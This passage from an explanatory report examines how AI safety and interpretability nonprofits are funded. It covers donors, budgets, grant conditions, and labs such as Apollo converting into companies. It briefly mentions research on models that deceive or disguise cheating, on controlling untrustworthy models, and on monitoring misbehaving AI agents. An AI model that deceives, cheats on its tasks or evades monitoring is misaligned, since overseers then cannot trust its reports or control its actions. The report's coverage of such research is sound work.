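Transluce's funding could also affect how people read the report. In 2025 it received more than five times as much from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as from OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI's defenders may attribute a harsh report to those donations, while critics may attribute a mild one to Transluce's hope of keeping its access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.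 They haven't finalised the terms, so Transluce has a reason to maintain a good relationship with OpenAI while it writes its first report.

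## Where the money comes from and how the labs compare

The six nonprofit and public projects differ widely in who pays them and how much they get.

| Project | Legal form | Main income | Latest known budget or award | Staff | Main output | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 501(c)(3) charity | Grants and company donations | $2.8 million revenue, year undisclosed | 15, some part-time | Pythia models, interpretability tools | None reported |
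| Neuronpedia | Project hosted by a charity, Ashgro | Small grants and donations | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Website for exploring and steering models | Only graphs that Anthropic published |
| NDIF | University facility | US National Science Foundation | $9 million over four years | Undisclosed | Remote access to large open-weight models | None |
| Ai2 | 501(c)(3) charity | Fund for Science and Technology, NSF, Nvidia | $152 million over five years for one project | About 200 (March 2026) | Olmo models and their training data | None reported |
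| Transluce | 501(c)(3) charity | Donations, some earned revenue | $6.9 million income in 2024 | 7 in 2024 | Tools and public evaluations | Six-week OpenAI pilot, due to start in December 2026 |
| LawZero | Canadian nonprofit | Canadian and German governments | Up to C$300 million, schedule undisclosed | About 40 (July 2026) | Research towards Scientist AI | None reported |

The budget column mixes yearly income with awards that last several years. Spread evenly, NDIF's award comes to $2.25 million a year, slightly less than EleutherAI's listed revenue. LawZero is growing fastest. Two months before the government announcement, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected about 100 staff within a year and eventually well over 300.

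A larger budget doesn't seem to give a lab more access to closed models. Ai2 and LawZero have far larger budgets than Transluce, but Transluce is the only one of the six labs known to have an agreement to work inside a developer. Developers invite in organisations that evaluate their models, whereas Ai2 and LawZero mainly work on models of their own.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety research. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and it began as a way for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient Giving has supported EleutherAI, Neuronpedia and David Bau's group at Northeastern.

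Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million from Coefficient, about 60 times EleutherAI's four-year grant. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models.

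Coefficient also invests in AI companies, which could give it a financial interest in the policies it pays people to study. To avoid this conflict, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gives much smaller grants and concentrates on academic research. Its 2026 interpretability call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). Manifund estimates that the foundation gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $20 million in 2026. One project on Schmidt Sciences' list is a guardrail meant as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI", which is close to LawZero's plan. The foundation is also running an interpretability competition with NDIF.

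The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as a way to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, one of LawZero's first backers. It recommended about $34 million in 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million in 115 grants in its main round of 2026. Tallinn's priorities include technical research and restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, joined him in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of that year's main round. A lab that applies to SFF to avoid depending on Coefficient may therefore still receive Moskovitz's money.

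Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. So far, little of that money has gone to work like that of the six labs. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also includes plans for a $10 million open call in summer 2026. *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* (Almeida, 2026) lists the first recipients. They include the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, but no interpretability labs. These foundations mostly understand the public interest in AI as a matter of rights, jobs and democracy, while Coefficient and SFF put more weight on catastrophic risks.

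The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders of outside evaluation. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* says the model safety programme will fund independent testing, industry standards and research on interpreting and controlling models. Manifund reports that the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants by November 1, 2026.

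The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. A lab that used the foundation's money to test ChatGPT would be judging a product that its funder's future grants depend on. In another case, OpenAI gave money to researchers through a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute rather than directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

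Employees and early investors who own shares in AI companies may soon have much more to give. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Associated Press in 560 The Answer, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, 2026). *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate that donors could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Only a fraction would reach AI safety, because donors must first sell their shares, decide how quickly to give and choose between causes. Even 1 percent of the lower figure would be $370 million a year, but all these estimates are speculative.

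*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gifts from Anthropic's staff will favour research that Anthropic can use, such as evaluations and alignment work, and that groups that want the company to slow down or stop will get little. The essay says this could happen without anyone giving instructions, because donors support what they agree with. That is plausible, and it would affect which labs exist as well as what they publish. But critics of the companies have other possible funders. Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, and the Astralis Foundation, which expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

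### FAR.AI and Sampura Research

FAR.AI, a nonprofit outside the six cases, is an example of how much money is now available. The lab, which published the study of probe penalties and disguised cheating, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the lab planned to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and support more than 20 fellows each year.

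Part of this money is for bringing researchers together rather than for research. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records a two-year grant of $6.65 million for events and similar programmes. If the $30 million includes this grant, the grant is about a fifth of the total.

FAR.AI calls its funders diverse and names five main ones: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. Some of these funders overlap, since Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't list how much each funder promised, so readers can't tell whether the lab could survive without its largest funder.

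Two former Google researchers, Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, set up Sampura Research in 2026 to combine human and AI judgment when checking models. For example, their system might pass a decision to a person when its AI component has low confidence. NDTV Profit reported that they had raised $6.5 million and had pledges of another $4.2 million. The money already raised is nearly as much as Transluce took in during 2024.

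The research case for Sampura is still uncertain. In a 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people and AI together were only modestly better than AI alone at identifying vulnerabilities. Some of the team lost interest, and Jain continued partly with his own money. He and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI. Donors are willing to put millions into a question that a developer's researchers had considered unpromising. This is a good use of a nonprofit if commercial labs drop such questions too early.

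### How much the field spends

Nobody publishes a total for nonprofit interpretability research alone. For AI safety as a whole, the best starting point is Manifund's list of 13 funders, whose donations total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

The 2025 total includes $409 million from Coefficient, some of it from a fund with a broader remit. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million reduces the total to $508 million. Either way, Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the money in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54 percent in 2026 because other funders are growing too.

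These totals could be too high or too low. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to a training organisation that then makes its own grants. The 2026 figure relies on several guesses, including $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. The totals leave out governments, Humanity AI and Ai2's main backer. They also include policy work, events and training, so research labs get only part of the money. Some commitments are spread over more than one year, such as Redwood's grant, which covers two.

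Even with these uncertainties, the field has far less money than the companies it studies. Anthropic's $65 billion round was about 35 times what all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Anthropic will spend the money on much more than research, but if a tenth went to research, that would still be about three and a half times the expected donations.

### How the form of funding affects research

Project grants have the most direct effect on what labs study, because the funder chooses the question. Schmidt Sciences' call for interpretability proposals was about deception, which the funder defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Applicants could propose ways to detect deception, steer models towards truthfulness or use these methods in practice. A lab that wanted to study how models learn arithmetic would have needed another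 funder or a way to connect its work to deception.

Funders also specify what a project must produce. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write open course materials and run a mentorship programme. Outsiders can check whether the group did what it promised, but the researchers have less room to change course and need a new grant after two years. Ai2 may face more of these constraints if its main backer has moved from general support to funding specific proposals.

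Schmidt Sciences also capped indirect costs, such as rent and administration, at 10 percent. Some fiscal sponsors charge up to 15 percent, so a project that counted its sponsor's fee as an indirect cost might have to pay part of it from other money. Delays are another problem for small labs, which can't hire based on a proposal alone. Proposals were due May 26 and decisions were due in the summer, but the foundation had announced no winners by November 1, though applicants may have heard privately.

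Unrestricted gifts let a lab choose its own research questions. Transluce says donations allow it to make longer-term bets and to put the public interest first when customers want something else. Its mental health evaluation supports the second claim, since no developer paid for it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists both restricted and unrestricted funding from Coefficient, with $2.74 million for a tracker of data centres and $22.7 million for general support.

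General support still gives a donor influence. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for computing and salaries. Jain first asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, and Coefficient encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal. The grant let him work on his own idea, but the funder helped determine that he would do it in a new organisation with millions of dollars. A larger lab also has more salaries to pay when it next asks for money.

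Donors can also influence recipients with money they haven't yet paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Epoch's $22.7 million is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient's staff recommended for it over three years. If the rest comes in yearly instalments, Epoch has a reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient, even though Epoch can spend the money as it likes.

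Earned revenue pulls research towards what customers will buy. FAR.AI consults for developers and charges them so that donors don't subsidise private companies, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. The policy is sensible, but the organisations that can pay full price are the ones whose models FAR.AI studies. The evaluator Apollo Research has gone further and set up a team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Developers and their customers have an obvious use for such software, but there isn't the same demand for work on risks to people who never buy anything from Apollo.

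Public money often comes with geographical or institutional limits, which affect where researchers work and who can use what they build but don't dictate scientific results. NDIF, for example, requires a US affiliation or collaborator. AI Forge, a US government programme for research on interpretability and control, is taking proposals from US universities for awards of about $1.5 million, so independent nonprofits can't lead them. LawZero will spend some of its grant in the two countries that fund it, and Canada's AI minister said the investment would ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

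State support is also larger than what private donors had offered LawZero. It had raised just over US$35 million by the time of its Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero is trying to train a new kind of model, which takes much more computing than studying existing ones, so it had more reason than most nonprofits to accept a government's conditions.

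### When nonprofits become companies

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Its board later announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and the nonprofit was to receive shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

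Investors played a large part in OpenAI's restructuring. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains that part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions, including a commitment that a nonprofit foundation would continue to govern the company. The nonprofit therefore survived and became very rich, but most of the research now happens in a company with outside shareholders.

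Evaluators have begun to make similar changes. Apollo Research, which had operated as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It expects AI safety to become a large market. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes charitable grants, also invested.

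A charity can't give its property to private investors. Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to take and paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit's remaining money will go towards its original mission. Paying for the property protects the donors' money better than a free transfer would, but if the researchers move to the company, the charity still loses most of its ability to continue their work.

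Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, it will have a second mission director. Mission directors hold a third of the seats either way, so the other directors could outvote them unless the announcement omits some of their powers.

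The change matters for Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which partly concerns OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaving models. Apollo now sells monitoring software and is looking first for customers that build or use the most advanced agents. Reporting gaps in OpenAI's monitoring could increase demand for Apollo's product, but harsh criticism could drive away a possible customer. Apollo may well report accurately, but readers should know about both incentives.

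Luthien, another AI safety group, is also becoming a public benefit corporation. Its charter lets an outside guardian of its mission choose a director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. For now it relies on its founders to protect the mission, and their shares carry seven votes each. If other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors only if the founders remain committed to it.

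Apollo's argument that research needs a company to reach a large scale looks weaker after the donations of 2026. METR's fundraising and the money recommended for Redwood show that donors will now fund large-scale research. The argument is more convincing for products, because donors have little reason to pay for software that businesses would buy, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to finance developing it.

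LawZero may face this problem. Its managers have talked about selling a guardrail for existing models and working with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. Ramadori told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. The pressure to sell that product will probably grow once the government money runs out.
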